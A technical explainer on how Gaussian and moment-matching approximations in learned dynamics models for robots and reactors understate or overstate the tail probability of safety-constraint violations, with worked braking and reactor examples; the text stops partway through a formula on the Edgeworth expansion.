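# How Gaussian and moment-matching approximations in learned dynamics models hide tail risk

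## What a risk estimate from a learned dynamics model consists of

A learned dynamics model is fitted to recorded data and predicts how a system will change from one moment to the next. Engineers use such models for robots, vehicles, chemical reactors and heating systems whose physics is too complicated or too poorly known to write out in full. Before running a plan on the real machine, they can use the model to estimate how likely the plan is to end in a collision, an overheated tank or a fall. This practice now extends well beyond small control problems. *WorldFailBench* (2026) describes how robotics researchers run candidate policies inside large learned models that predict future observations, and use the outcome to judge the policies before deployment.

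To predict many steps ahead quickly, many methods approximate the distribution over states at every step with a Gaussian, which is fully determined by its mean and covariance. The Gaussian can match the true mean and covariance and still give an extreme outcome a probability that is wrong by a large factor. This matters for risk estimates because the worst accidents are usually rare.

### From recorded data to a probability

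A wheeled robot is driving toward a line on a warehouse floor and must not cross it within 50 steps, each lasting 0.1 seconds. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one instant, here its position and speed. The *action* is the motor command for one step, and the *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. The *horizon* is the period the risk estimate covers, here 50 steps. A *constraint violation* occurs when the state enters a forbidden region, here any position past the line.

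An engineer drives the robot for a minute and records 600 transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Fitting a regression to these transitions produces a *one-step model*, which gives a distribution over the next state for any current state and action. To predict 50 steps ahead, the engineer starts from the robot's present state, uses the policy to choose an action, predicts the next state, and feeds that prediction back into the model. Repeating this to the end of the horizon produces a *rollout*. Suppose the prediction for step 50 is a Gaussian centred 30 cm short of a line the robot must not cross, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The line is then three standard deviations from the mean, so the predicted probability of being past it at that step is 0.135%, or about 1 in 740. The engineer repeats this calculation for the other 49 steps and uses some rule to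 combine the 50 probabilities into the risk estimate for the safety case.

*Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2017) took this approach with two simulated cars approaching a junction. The state consisted of both cars' positions and velocities, the action was the force on one car, and the forbidden region was any state with both cars close to the junction's centre. The method used a Gaussian to compute the probability of a safe state at each step, multiplied these probabilities over the horizon, and ran a policy only if the product exceeded 0.9. *SafePILCO* (2020) is a software tool that does much the same calculation.

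In 48 training runs, the method caused 30 collisions in 526 trials, or 5.7%. A version without the check, and with only a weak penalty on dangerous states, collided 614 times in 720 trials. The 5.7% rate is within the 10% that the threshold permitted, which is decent evidence that the estimates were usable for risks of around one in ten. It is not evidence about much smaller risks. At a true risk of one in ten thousand, 526 trials would produce 0.05 collisions on average, so seeing none would not show whether the estimate was right or ten times too low.

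### What the one-step model contains

The next state is uncertain for two reasons. *Process noise*, which machine-learning papers often call aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness that is new at every step, such as a wheel slipping or a gust of wind. *Model uncertainty*, often called epistemic uncertainty, is ignorance about fixed dynamics, such as the friction of the warehouse floor, and more data would remove it. Over a long horizon, noise pushes the robot forward on some steps and back on others, while a wrong value for the friction pushes it the same way on all 50.

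A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer begins with a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs should resemble each other, which usually falls off with the distance between the inputs. The data then narrow the distribution down to functions that pass close to the recorded points. Write $z$ for a state and action together, $y$ for the recorded changes of state, $K$ for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs, $k_z$ for the kernel values between $z$ and each recorded input, and $\sigma_w^2$ for the variance of the process noise. For one component of the state, the function's value at $z$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean and variance

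$$\mu(z)=k_z^\top (K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad s^2(z)=k(z,z)-k_z^\top (K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}k_z .$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the recorded changes. The variance $s^2(z)$ starts from its value before any data and shrinks by an amount that depends on how close the recorded inputs lie to $z$. This variance measures model uncertainty, and the total variance of the predicted change of state is $s^2(z)+\sigma_w^2$. In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) built PILCO, the learning method that the junction study extended, on a model of this kind. They argue for such a model on the grounds that a small data set is compatible with many functions, and a model that uses only one of them gives arbitrary predictions away from the data with no sign that they are arbitrary.

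The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, and the usual kernels suit smooth motion better than the sudden jumps that occur when a foot or gripper makes contact. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) instead used an *ensemble of probabilistic neural networks*. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state, and the variance represents process noise. The training loss is the squared prediction error divided by the variance, plus the logarithm of the variance, so it penalizes variances that are too small or too large. To represent model uncertainty, the researchers trained five networks, each on its own random resample of the transitions. The networks' predictions are similar where data are plentiful and tend to diverge where data are sparse.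 The spread between them is a rougher measure than $s^2(z)$, and Chua and colleagues warn that a single network's variance can take any value on inputs unlike the training data.

### Step risk, path risk and the tail

*Step risk* is the probability of a violation at one given time step. *Path risk* is the probability of at least one violation over the whole horizon. With $S$ for the set of safe states and $T$ for the number of steps, path risk is

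$$1-\Pr(x_1\in S,\;x_2\in S,\;\ldots,\;x_T\in S).$$

*Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) describes the same event in terms of the worst step, since a path violates the constraint exactly when its worst step does. Path risk depends on the joint distribution of all the states, so the 50 separate step risks do not determine it. If every step has a risk of 0.1%, the path risk can range from 0.1%, when the same rollouts violate the constraint at every step, to 5%, when each violating rollout does so at only one step. The risk is near the low end for a robot that rolls over the line and stays there, and nearer the high end for a drone that gusts of wind might knock into a wall at any moment.

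A *chance constraint* requires the probability of violation to stay below a stated level, such as a path risk of at most 0.1%. Many planners constrain each step separately because the calculation is easier. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) argues that such constraints do not bound the probability of colliding at some point along the path, which is the probability that matters to a passenger. Even a correct path risk covers only the instants that the model predicts. If the model predicts positions a tenth of a second apart, a drone flying at 5 m/s moves half a metre between them and can hit a thin obstacle even though both predicted positions are clear. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) describes the same problem with checks made at waypoints.

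The *tail* is the part of a distribution far from its centre, where outcomes are extreme and improbable. Small errors can change tail probabilities by a large factor. If the true standard deviation of the warehouse robot's position at step 50 is 12 cm instead of 10 cm, the probability of being past the line rises from 0.135% to 0.62%, more than fourfold. The probability of being at least 5 cm ahead of the predicted position rises only from 31% to 34%. A model can therefore look well calibrated on ordinary test data and still give a badly wrong probability of violating the constraint.

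### Why a multi-step prediction is not Gaussian

Both a Gaussian process and a single probabilistic network give a Gaussian for the next state when the current state is known exactly. That holds for the first step of a rollout. At the second step the input is itself uncertain, and the prediction has to average over every value it might take:

$$p(x_{t+1})=\int p\big(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,\pi(x_t)\big)\,p(x_t)\,dx_t .$$

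Here $\pi$ is the policy, $p(x_t)$ is the distribution of the current state, and the first factor is the one-step model. The integral is a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians, one for each possible current state, each with its own mean and variance. If $p(x_t)$ is Gaussian, the mixture is also Gaussian if the mean is an affine function of $x_t$ and the variance is constant. Learned models generally break both conditions, because the predicted mean is nonlinear in $x_t$ and the variance grows where data are scarce.

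A robot that slows at 1 m/s² needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from speed $v$. Suppose its speed at the start of braking is Gaussian with mean 1.0 m/s and standard deviation 0.2 m/s. At the mean speed, it stops in 50 cm. At two standard deviations below the mean, 0.6 m/s, it stops in 18 cm, and at two above, 1.4 m/s, it needs 98 cm. Because stopping distance is a curved function of speed, these equal and opposite deviations shorten the stop by 32 cm or lengthen it by 48 cm. A Gaussian is symmetric, so it cannot capture this asymmetry, and here the longer side is toward the line.

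In *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) passed a Gaussian input through a Gaussian process trained on 15 points and obtained an output distribution with two separate peaks, a worse distortion than skew. They also note that the integral for the output distribution generally has no closed form. The problem compounds over later steps because the second step's non-Gaussian output is the third step's input.

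Most practical methods stop the growth in complexity by approximating the predicted state distribution as a Gaussian at every step. They do this either by linearization, which treats the model as a straight line around the predicted mean, or by moment matching, which keeps the exact mean and covariance of each step's output. Speed remains the main reason for this approximation. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), for example, uses linearization to control batch chemical processes because it is computationally efficient. Particle methods avoid the Gaussian by carrying sampled states forward one by one, but they require more computation.

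Applying the integral step by step is also a simplification, because it amounts to drawing a new function from the Gaussian process, or a new network from the ensemble, at every step. This makes model uncertainty behave like process noise. The floor's friction does not change during the run, so a faithful rollout would draw one function or network at the start and keep it throughout.

### Three errors in one number

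Let $\hat r$ be the path risk in the report that lands on the engineer's desk and $r_{\text{real}}$ the path risk of the real robot. Two further quantities lie between them. One is $r_{\text{model}}$, the risk that the learned model implies if someone could compute it exactly, with one function kept through each rollout. The other is $r_{\text{approx}}$, the risk that the chosen approximation would give with unlimited computing. The total error is then

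$$\hat r-r_{\text{real}}=\underbrace{(\hat r-r_{\text{approx}})}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{(r_{\text{approx}}-r_{\text{model}})}_{\text{propagation error}}+\underbrace{(r_{\text{model}}-r_{\text{real}})}_{\text{model error}} .$$

The error terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. An approximation that overstates risk may offset a model that understates it, and the reported figure then matches observed outcomes until one of the two changes. Separating the terms is useful because each has its own remedy. *Error Propagation in Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a similar three-way division for a related class of problems, and notes that isolating the sampling term lets one replace plain random sampling with a more refined scheme. The following sections cover propagation error, then sampling error, then model error.

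Propagation error comes from the Gaussian approximation and the step-by-step simplification. In *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019) isolate this error by assuming that the real dynamics are a draw from the Gaussian process, which sets model error to zero. They warn that the moment-matching check in the junction study, which three of them had written earlier, can underestimate the uncertainty and accept controllers that violate the constraints.

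Sampling error arises when the estimate comes from a finite number of random rollouts. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, define the plain estimator as the fraction of sampled rollouts that end in failure, and note that it is inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare. If the true path risk is 0.1%, 1,000 rollouts have a 37% chance of including no violations, which gives an estimate of zero. Linearization and moment matching use no random draws, so they have no sampling error. Their output is the same on every run, which can make it look more precise than it is.

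Model error remains when the other two are gone. A Gaussian process's uncertainty covers only the functions that its kernel makes plausible. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a car on bumpy ground, where a badly chosen kernel setting can both bias the predicted terrain height and make the stated uncertainty too small.

Missing data can distort a risk estimate far more. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt a neural-network simulator of a four-legged robot from 10,000 recorded rows, none of which was a fall. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes when run in physics instead of the learned simulator. Training had steered them toward states where the simulator's errors made them look better than they were.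 These states were about seven times further from the recorded data than those reached by the policy that came with the original model. More rollouts in those simulators would have measured the simulated fall rate more precisely, but would not have revealed the falls in physics.

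## How a Gaussian is carried forward and turned into a risk figure

At each step of a rollout, Gaussian propagation passes a Gaussian for the current state through the policy and the learned model, then computes the mean and covariance that define the Gaussian for the next state. Linearization, sigma points and moment matching differ only in how they compute the mean and covariance. The risk figure then depends on how many standard deviations lie between the mean and the limit.

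### One step of the calculation

The current state has mean $\bar x_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. The policy turns the uncertain state into an uncertain action, so the state and action together, $z$, have a joint distribution. Gaussian propagation treats this distribution as a Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $P$, which is inexact if the policy is nonlinear, for example because the motors have a maximum torque. In PILCO, Deisenroth and colleagues keep the action within its limits by passing it through a sum of two sine waves. They use sines because the mean and variance of the sine of a Gaussian variable have exact formulas.

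For one component of the state, let $\Delta$ be the change over the next step. The Gaussian process gives it a mean $\mu(z)$ and a variance $s^2(z)+\sigma_w^2$ when $z$ is known. The laws of iterated expectation and total variance extend this to an uncertain $z$:

$$\mathbb E[\Delta]=\mathbb E_z[\mu(z)],\qquad \operatorname{Var}[\Delta]=\mathbb E_z[s^2(z)]+\sigma_w^2+\operatorname{Var}_z[\mu(z)].$$

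The term $\mathbb E_z[s^2(z)]$ is the model uncertainty, averaged over the robot's possible current states. The term $\sigma_w^2$ is the process noise. The last term, $\operatorname{Var}_z[\mu(z)]$, arises because different current states lead to different predicted changes, and it would remain even with perfectly known dynamics and no noise.

The next state is the current state plus the change, so

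$$\bar x_{t+1}=\bar x_t+\mathbb E[\Delta],\qquad \Sigma_{t+1}=\Sigma_t+\operatorname{Var}[\Delta]+\operatorname{Cov}[x_t,\Delta]+\operatorname{Cov}[\Delta,x_t].$$

The covariance terms are easy to overlook but can dominate the result. Suppose drag removes 10% of a robot's speed at every step, and the speed has a standard deviation of 20 cm/s. A faster robot loses more speed, so the covariance between speed and its change is negative, and the spread shrinks to 18 cm/s after one step and 2.4 cm/s after twenty. A shortcut that evaluates the Gaussian process only at the mean ignores how the change depends on the state, so it would keep the spread at 20 cm/s. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, found this shortcut very conservative in an example with friction, but note that it becomes overconfident when the covariance is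 positive, as it is when deviations grow.

In a simulation of the same friction example, Hewing and colleagues found that the spread grew much faster under a fixed sequence of actions than under a controller that corrected deviations as they appeared. A risk estimate for a robot that will correct itself should therefore propagate uncertainty under the robot's feedback policy rather than under a list of planned actions.

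### Linearization

Linearization replaces the curve $\mu(z)$ with its tangent at the mean input $m$. With $g$ for the gradient of $\mu$ at $m$, the quantities above become

$$\mathbb E[\Delta]\approx\mu(m),\qquad \operatorname{Var}[\Delta]\approx g^\top P g+s^2(m)+\sigma_w^2,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}[z,\Delta]\approx Pg .$$

This approximation passes the mean through the model and uses the model's slope at the mean to propagate the covariance $P$. With several state components, the gradients form the rows of the Jacobian matrix $J$, and the first variance term becomes $JPJ^\top$. The extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, uses the same approximation.

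The braking robot's stopping distance is $v^2/2$, where the speed $v$ has a mean of 1.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The slope at the mean speed is 1.0, so linearization gives a mean distance of 50 cm with a standard deviation of 20 cm. The exact values are 52 cm and 20.2 cm. Linearization is accurate here because the curve bends only slightly over the range of likely speeds.

Linearization is inaccurate when the slope at the mean is unrepresentative of the slope nearby. At a local maximum of $\mu$ the slope is zero, so linearization adds no variance for uncertainty about the current state, even though the predicted change is smaller on both sides. On a short steep stretch it adds too much. In the two-peaked example of Scampicchio and colleagues, linearization considerably overestimated the variance. They note that it can also underestimate the variance, so the method is not conservative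 or optimistic in general.

Linearization also evaluates the model uncertainty at a single point, the mean $m$. If the mean trajectory runs along well-recorded states but the edges of the distribution reach unrecorded ones, $s^2(m)$ is small and the average $\mathbb E_z[s^2(z)]$ is much larger. A second-order expansion corrects some of this by adding half the trace of $HP$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $s^2$ at $m$. Scampicchio and colleagues report that controllers often drop this correction to save time. This omission matters for a risk estimate because the unrecorded states at the edge are often the dangerous ones.

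### Sigma points

The sigma-point method, also called the unscented transform, needs no derivatives. It represents the input Gaussian by a small set of chosen points, runs each one through the model, and computes the mean and variance of the results. With $n$ input dimensions there are $2n+1$ points:

$$z_0=m,\qquad z_{\pm j}=m\pm\sqrt{n+\lambda}\,L_j,\quad j=1,\ldots,n.$$

Here $L_j$ is the $j$-th column of a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top=P$, and $\lambda$ controls how far the points lie from the mean. The points' weights sum to one. The weighted mean of the outputs $\mu(z_j)$ approximates $\mathbb E[\Delta]$, and their weighted variance approximates $\operatorname{Var}_z[\mu(z)]$. In the version Scampicchio and colleagues describe, the model uncertainty again comes from the central point alone.

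With one uncertain input and $n+\lambda=3$, the braking example needs three speeds: 1.0 m/s with weight 2/3, and 0.65 and 1.35 m/s with weight 1/6 each. Their stopping distances are 50, 21 and 91 cm. The weighted mean is 52 cm and the weighted standard deviation is 20.2 cm, both exact. This works because the points lie far enough from the mean to capture the curvature that the tangent misses.

The mean and covariance determine the positions of the sigma points, so every run gives the same answer. The method uses the outputs at these points only to fit another Gaussian. The points are not a random sample, and the fraction that violates a constraint does not estimate the risk. A system with twelve state variables and two actions needs 29 points per step, far fewer than the thousands of samples needed to estimate a small probability directly.

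### Exact moment matching

For some models, the averages over $z$ have exact formulas. The best-known case is a Gaussian process with the *squared-exponential kernel*,

$$k(z,z')=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(z-z')^\top\Lambda^{-1}(z-z')\big),$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ sets the size of the function's variation and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the squared distances over which it varies. Seen as a function of $z$, this kernel is a bell-shaped bump around $z'$. The model's mean is a weighted sum of such bumps, one for each recorded input $z_i$, with weights $\beta=(K+\sigma_w^2I)^{-1}y$.

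The average of a Gaussian bump over a Gaussian distribution is

$$q_i=\sigma_f^2\,\big|P\Lambda^{-1}+I\big|^{-1/2}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(z_i-m)^\top(P+\Lambda)^{-1}(z_i-m)\big),$$

and the exact mean change is $\mathbb E[\Delta]=\beta^\top q$. Uncertainty about the input makes each bump wider, from $\Lambda$ to $P+\Lambda$, and lower. The calculation amounts to blurring the learned function by the spread of the current state before reading off its value.

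The variance needs the average product of every pair of bumps, $Q_{ij}=\mathbb E_z[k(z,z_i)\,k(z,z_j)]$. This also has an exact formula, because the product of two Gaussian bumps is another Gaussian bump. The terms of the total variance are then

$$\operatorname{Var}_z[\mu(z)]=\beta^\top Q\beta-(\beta^\top q)^2,\qquad \mathbb E_z[s^2(z)]=\sigma_f^2-\operatorname{tr}\!\big((K+\sigma_w^2I)^{-1}Q\big).$$

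The expression for $\mathbb E_z[s^2(z)]$ includes an effect that linearization omits. When part of the state distribution lies far from all recorded inputs, the entries of $Q$ shrink and the model uncertainty rises toward its prior value. Similar calculations give the covariance between the state and its change, and between different components of the change. These components vary together because they depend on the same uncertain input.

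With 1,000 data points, the matrix $Q$ has a million entries, and the method needs one such matrix for every pair of state components. Exact formulas for the moments also exist for polynomial and periodic kernels, but generally not for deep neural networks, so propagating a Gaussian through a network requires approximating the moments.

Moment matching is exact only for a Gaussian input. Later in a rollout the true input is no longer Gaussian, so even the mean and covariance drift away from those that the model implies. Scampicchio and colleagues explain that the result at each step is the Gaussian that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. That measure covers the whole distribution, and once a Gaussian's mean and covariance are matched, it cannot be adjusted to fit the probability beyond a particular limit.

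The name a paper gives its propagation method can mislead, so it is safer to judge a risk figure by the update equations. The chemical-reactor paper *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* describes its propagation as a "moment matching method with a first-order Taylor approximation", which is linearization. It also sets the covariances between the reactor's ten state variables to zero at every step, although variables such as the reactor and jacket temperatures influence each other.

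### What moment matching gained in PILCO

PILCO, a policy-search method from 2011, learns a controller from very little data. It first applies random commands to the system and fits a Gaussian process to the recorded results. It then predicts the outcome of a candidate policy by moment matching, and uses the predicted Gaussians to compute an expected cost that depends on the distance from the target state. Because every step has an exact formula, PILCO can also compute how the cost changes with each policy parameter and use these gradients to improve the policy. It then runs the new policy on the system, refits the model with the added data and repeats.

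In their journal paper, Deisenroth and colleagues compared moment matching with linearization inside this loop on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, and in the other, a two-link arm with two motors had to swing itself upright and balance. They repeated the learning from eight random starting points and tested each learned controller 20 times. A test succeeded if the tip of the pole or arm stayed close to the target for the last half second of a 2.5-second run.

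| | Linearization | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cart-pole | about 83% | about 95% |
| Success on double pendulum | about 80% | about 95% |
| Computing time per step | 5 to 10 times shorter | |

They explain that learning with linearization gets stuck in local minima (policies that no small change improves), largely because the variances are underestimated. The overconfident predictions also feed into later steps, which makes the problem worse over a long horizon. Variance also mattered in another of their experiments, where keeping moment matching but removing model uncertainty reduced the success rate on the cart-pole task from 94.5% to zero.

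These figures measure whether the learned controllers worked, not whether the predicted probabilities were right, and an average cost is far less sensitive to variance than a tail probability. The comparison is good evidence that linearization can understate variance on ordinary nonlinear tasks, but only indirect evidence about rare violations.

Early in learning, the double pendulum's simulated paths split into separate groups that no Gaussian could represent. After learning, the paths stayed together and the Gaussian fitted well. Deisenroth and colleagues attribute this to the cost function, which penalizes the wide Gaussian needed to cover several groups. So even if a Gaussian fits the simulated paths of a finished PILCO policy, it may fit poorly when the same model predicts the outcome of a policy from another source. Later variants of PILCO carry particles forward instead of a Gaussian.

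### From mean and covariance to a chance constraint

Many limits take the form $h^\top x\le b$, where $h$ picks out a direction in the state space and $b$ is the limit. For the warehouse robot, $h$ picks out the position and $b$ is the line on the floor. If the state is Gaussian, then $h^\top x$ is Gaussian with mean $h^\top\bar x_t$ and variance $h^\top\Sigma_t h$, and the step risk is

$$\Pr(h^\top x_t>b)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-h^\top\bar x_t}{\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma_t h}}\right),$$

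where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A chance constraint that allows a violation probability of at most $\varepsilon$ then becomes

$$h^\top\bar x_t+k\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma_t h}\le b,\qquad k=\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon).$$

The mean plus $k$ standard deviations must stay inside the limit. If the allowed probability of crossing the limit is 5%, $k=1.64$, and if it is 0.1%, $k=3.09$. The warehouse robot's predicted position is 30 cm short of the line with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A 0.1% constraint requires a margin of 30.9 cm, so the plan fails by 9 mm.

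This form is popular because it turns a statement about probability into an ordinary inequality that an optimizer can handle in milliseconds. It also makes small risks look easy to achieve, because going from a risk of one in a thousand to one in a million raises the multiplier $k$ only from 3.09 to 4.75. These values hold only if the tail is Gaussian. A multiplier that is valid for every distribution with the same mean and variance is much larger.

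If the state must stay between two limits or inside a region with several flat sides, the probability of leaving the region is at most the sum of the probabilities of crossing each side. Dividing the allowed probability $\varepsilon$ equally among the $n$ sides, so that each has $k=\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon/n)$, is therefore enough to keep the total within $\varepsilon$. This can be stricter than necessary when many sides are similar, and Hewing and colleagues suggest that constraining each side separately may be better in practice. The stated probability then applies to one side at one time step.

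Some papers state the allowed probability of violation and others the required probability of satisfaction. Confusing the two reverses the sign of $k$ and moves the plan toward the limit. Published formulas contain such slips. For $n$ sides and a required satisfaction probability of $p$, the 2017 text by Hewing and colleagues prints the quantile at $p/n$. With $p=0.95$ and four sides, this gives $k=-0.71$, whereas the correct level, $1-(1-p)/n$, gives 2.24. The reactor paper calls its 95% setting a probability of violation and uses 95% in one constraint and 5% in another, so one printed margin is negative. Its simulated controller behaves cautiously, which suggests the error is in the text, not the code.

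### Safe PILCO and cautious control

Safe PILCO, the method behind the junction study, adds risk to PILCO's loop through $Q$, the product of the per-step safety probabilities from the moment-matched Gaussians. Multiplying them treats the steps as independent. Polymenakos and colleagues choose the policy that maximizes $R+\xi Q$, where $R$ is the expected reward and $\xi$ is a weight on safety. A high reward can outweigh a low $Q$ in this sum, so the method also checks $Q$ against the threshold. If a policy fails this check, the method raises $\xi$ by a constant factor and optimizes again. If it passes, the method runs it and lowers $\xi$ so that the next round can put more weight on performance.

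The risk estimate thus serves as both part of the objective and the acceptance test. An optimizer that searches for a high $Q$ can find safe policies, but it can also find policies whose risk the Gaussian understates. The acceptance test cannot detect this error because it repeats the same calculation.

Cautious control applies the chance constraint while the system is running. A *model predictive controller* plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, measures the new state and plans again. Hewing and colleagues used a simple physical model for the known part of the dynamics and a Gaussian process for the rest. For a simulated underwater vehicle, their controller planned 35 steps of 0.1 seconds and propagated uncertainty by linearization. It kept the pitch angle two standard deviations inside its limit, which gives a nominal risk of 2.28% per step of exceeding that limit.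 A conventional controller that used a linear model and ignored uncertainty broke the pitch limit during both changes of target. The researchers state that they gave up strict guarantees in exchange for practical approximations that need little computation.

Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars*, took the same approach in a simulated race, where the controller had 30 milliseconds for each decision. The safe region was a disc around the nearest point of the track's centreline. For a disc of radius $r$, the mean position must stay within

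$$r-\sqrt{\chi^2_2(p)\,\lambda_{\max}}$$

of the centre, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the position in any direction and $\chi^2_2(p)$ is the quantile of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. This guarantees a probability of at least $p$ of staying on the track, provided that the position is Gaussian.

In the experiments, the researchers set $\chi^2_2(p)$ to 1, which corresponds to a guaranteed probability of only 39%. Against a nearly straight track edge, the resulting one-standard-deviation margin would allow a violation probability of about 16% at a single step. The researchers also tightened the constraint for only the first 15 of 30 planned steps and let the controller break it, with a penalty, when no feasible plan existed. The controller still did far better than the baseline, which had no learning. With a sparse Gaussian process, the version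 fast enough for the 30-millisecond limit, the average squared size of the track violations over 200 noisy runs was about one fiftieth of the baseline's, even after the researchers removed eight baseline runs in which the car lost the track completely. The margin worked as an adjustable amount of caution, but the experiment did not test whether any stated probability was correct.

The normal-quantile constraint is still in use. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies it at 95% per step to a simulated polymerization reactor whose temperature must stay within 2 °C of 90 °C. When the controller maximized production and constrained only the mean prediction, the first batch broke the limits severely. With the chance constraint, none of 20 simulated first batches broke them. Each two-hour batch has 144 control steps, so the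 20 batches have 2,880. If the true risk had been 5% at each step, the most the constraint allows, about 144 of those steps would have been violations. There were none, which suggests that the controller stayed well within the constraint. This is reassuring about the reactor but doesn't test whether the 95% is accurate.

*Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Vlaswinkel, Antunes and Willems, 2025) uses a Gaussian process to predict the cylinder pressure curve of a simulated engine from its fuel settings. The method treats each of four constrained quantities as Gaussian and rejects any setting with a combined violation probability above 5%. The model makes one prediction per setting, with no rollout, so the example shows only how mean and variance are converted to risk.

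Even there, the conversion assumes that the pressure in every cycle peaks at the same crank angle as the mean curve. Vlaswinkel and colleagues check the 200 bar limit on peak pressure at that angle. The real curve varies from cycle to cycle and can peak elsewhere, so the probability that it exceeds 200 bar at some angle is at least as large as the probability at that one angle, and usually larger. Even when the pressure at every angle is Gaussian, the peak pressure is not, because it is the maximum of several Gaussian variables.

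### A worked example with a known answer

A disturbance raises a reactor's temperature to 1 °C above its target. Over the next few minutes the deviation grows or shrinks to $y=e^x$ degrees, where $x$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The reactor must not exceed its target by more than 4 °C. The exponential is known exactly, so there is no model error, and any difference between the results is propagation error.

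The deviation exceeds 4 °C when $x$ exceeds $\ln 4=1.386$, which is 2.77 standard deviations above the mean of $x$. The exact risk is 0.0028, or about 1 in 360.

Linearization puts the mean of $y$ at $e^0=1$. The slope there is also 1, so the standard deviation stays at 0.5. The limit is then $(4-1)/0.5=6$ standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated risk is about 1 in a billion.

Moment matching uses the exact mean and variance of $y$:

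$$\mathbb E[y]=e^{0.125}=1.133,\qquad \operatorname{Var}[y]=e^{0.25}\big(e^{0.25}-1\big)=0.365 .$$

Moment matching gives a standard deviation of 0.604, which puts the limit 4.75 standard deviations from the mean and the estimated risk at about 1 in a million. This is a thousand times the result from linearization but still about 2,700 times too low. Three sigma points with $n+\lambda=3$ give a mean of 1.133, a standard deviation of 0.595 and a risk of 0.7 in a million, so almost all of moment matching's error remains.

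In this example, moment matching gives the exact mean and variance but is not conservative, although Deisenroth and colleagues call it "typically a conservative approximation". The exponential stretches the upper half of the distribution and compresses the lower half, so a moderately unusual $x$ is enough to produce a deviation of 4 °C. The Gaussian spreads the same variance evenly on both sides and even gives a probability of 3% to negative values of $y$, which are impossible.

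The error depends strongly on the probability the engineer specifies. Suppose the limit has not yet been fixed, and the engineer sets it at the mean plus $k$ standard deviations. The table shows how often the deviation would actually exceed it.

| Allowed violation | $k$ | True violation with moment matching | True violation with linearization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 6.6% | 11.5% |
| 2.28% | 2.00 | 4.4% | 8.3% |
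| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.74% | 1.8% |

Moment matching is wrong by a factor of 1.3 at an allowance of 5%, an error few experiments would detect, and by a factor of 74 at 0.01%. Tightening the allowance from 0.1% to 0.01% should cut the risk to a tenth, but it cuts the true risk only by about half.

The result also depends on the choice of variable. If an engineer modelled the logarithm of the deviation, $x$, instead of the deviation itself, linearization would give the exact answer of 0.0028, because $x$ is Gaussian and the limit is $\ln 4$. But the engineer has to know which transformation makes the distribution Gaussian. A logarithm is a natural guess for one growing disturbance, but there is rarely a natural guess for a learned model with ten interacting state variables.

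## When the Gaussian shape understates a violation, and when it overstates one

Even with an exact mean and covariance, a Gaussian can understate or overstate the probability of a violation, depending on how the dynamics distort the distribution and where the limit lies. Curved dynamics skew the distribution. A slip or a contact can split it into separate groups, and a stable region can draw in most trajectories while a few escape. Replacing the distribution with a Gaussian at every step discards the shape needed to predict the next step accurately.

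### Skew from curved dynamics

The braking robot's stopping distance has a mean of 52 cm and a standard deviation of 20.2 cm. Suppose the line is 115 cm ahead when braking begins. The robot crosses it if its speed exceeds 1.52 m/s, which has a probability of 0.49%. The line is 3.12 standard deviations above the mean, so the moment-matched Gaussian gives a probability of 0.09%, less than a fifth of the true risk.

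Suppose instead that the robot must roll at least 10 cm to clear a doorway. It stops too early if its speed is below 0.45 m/s, which has a probability of 0.29%. The same Gaussian gives 1.9%, more than six times the actual probability. Because the Gaussian is symmetric and the distribution of distances is skewed, it overstates the probability of very short rolls and understates the probability of very long ones.

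The *Edgeworth expansion*, a standard series of corrections to a Gaussian, describes this effect more generally. Let $\gamma$ be the skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean in units of the standard deviation, which is positive when the longer tail is on the high side. For a limit $k$ standard deviations above the mean, the first correction gives

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\approx 1-\Phi(k)+\frac{\gamma}{6}\,(k^2-1)\,\varphi(k),$$

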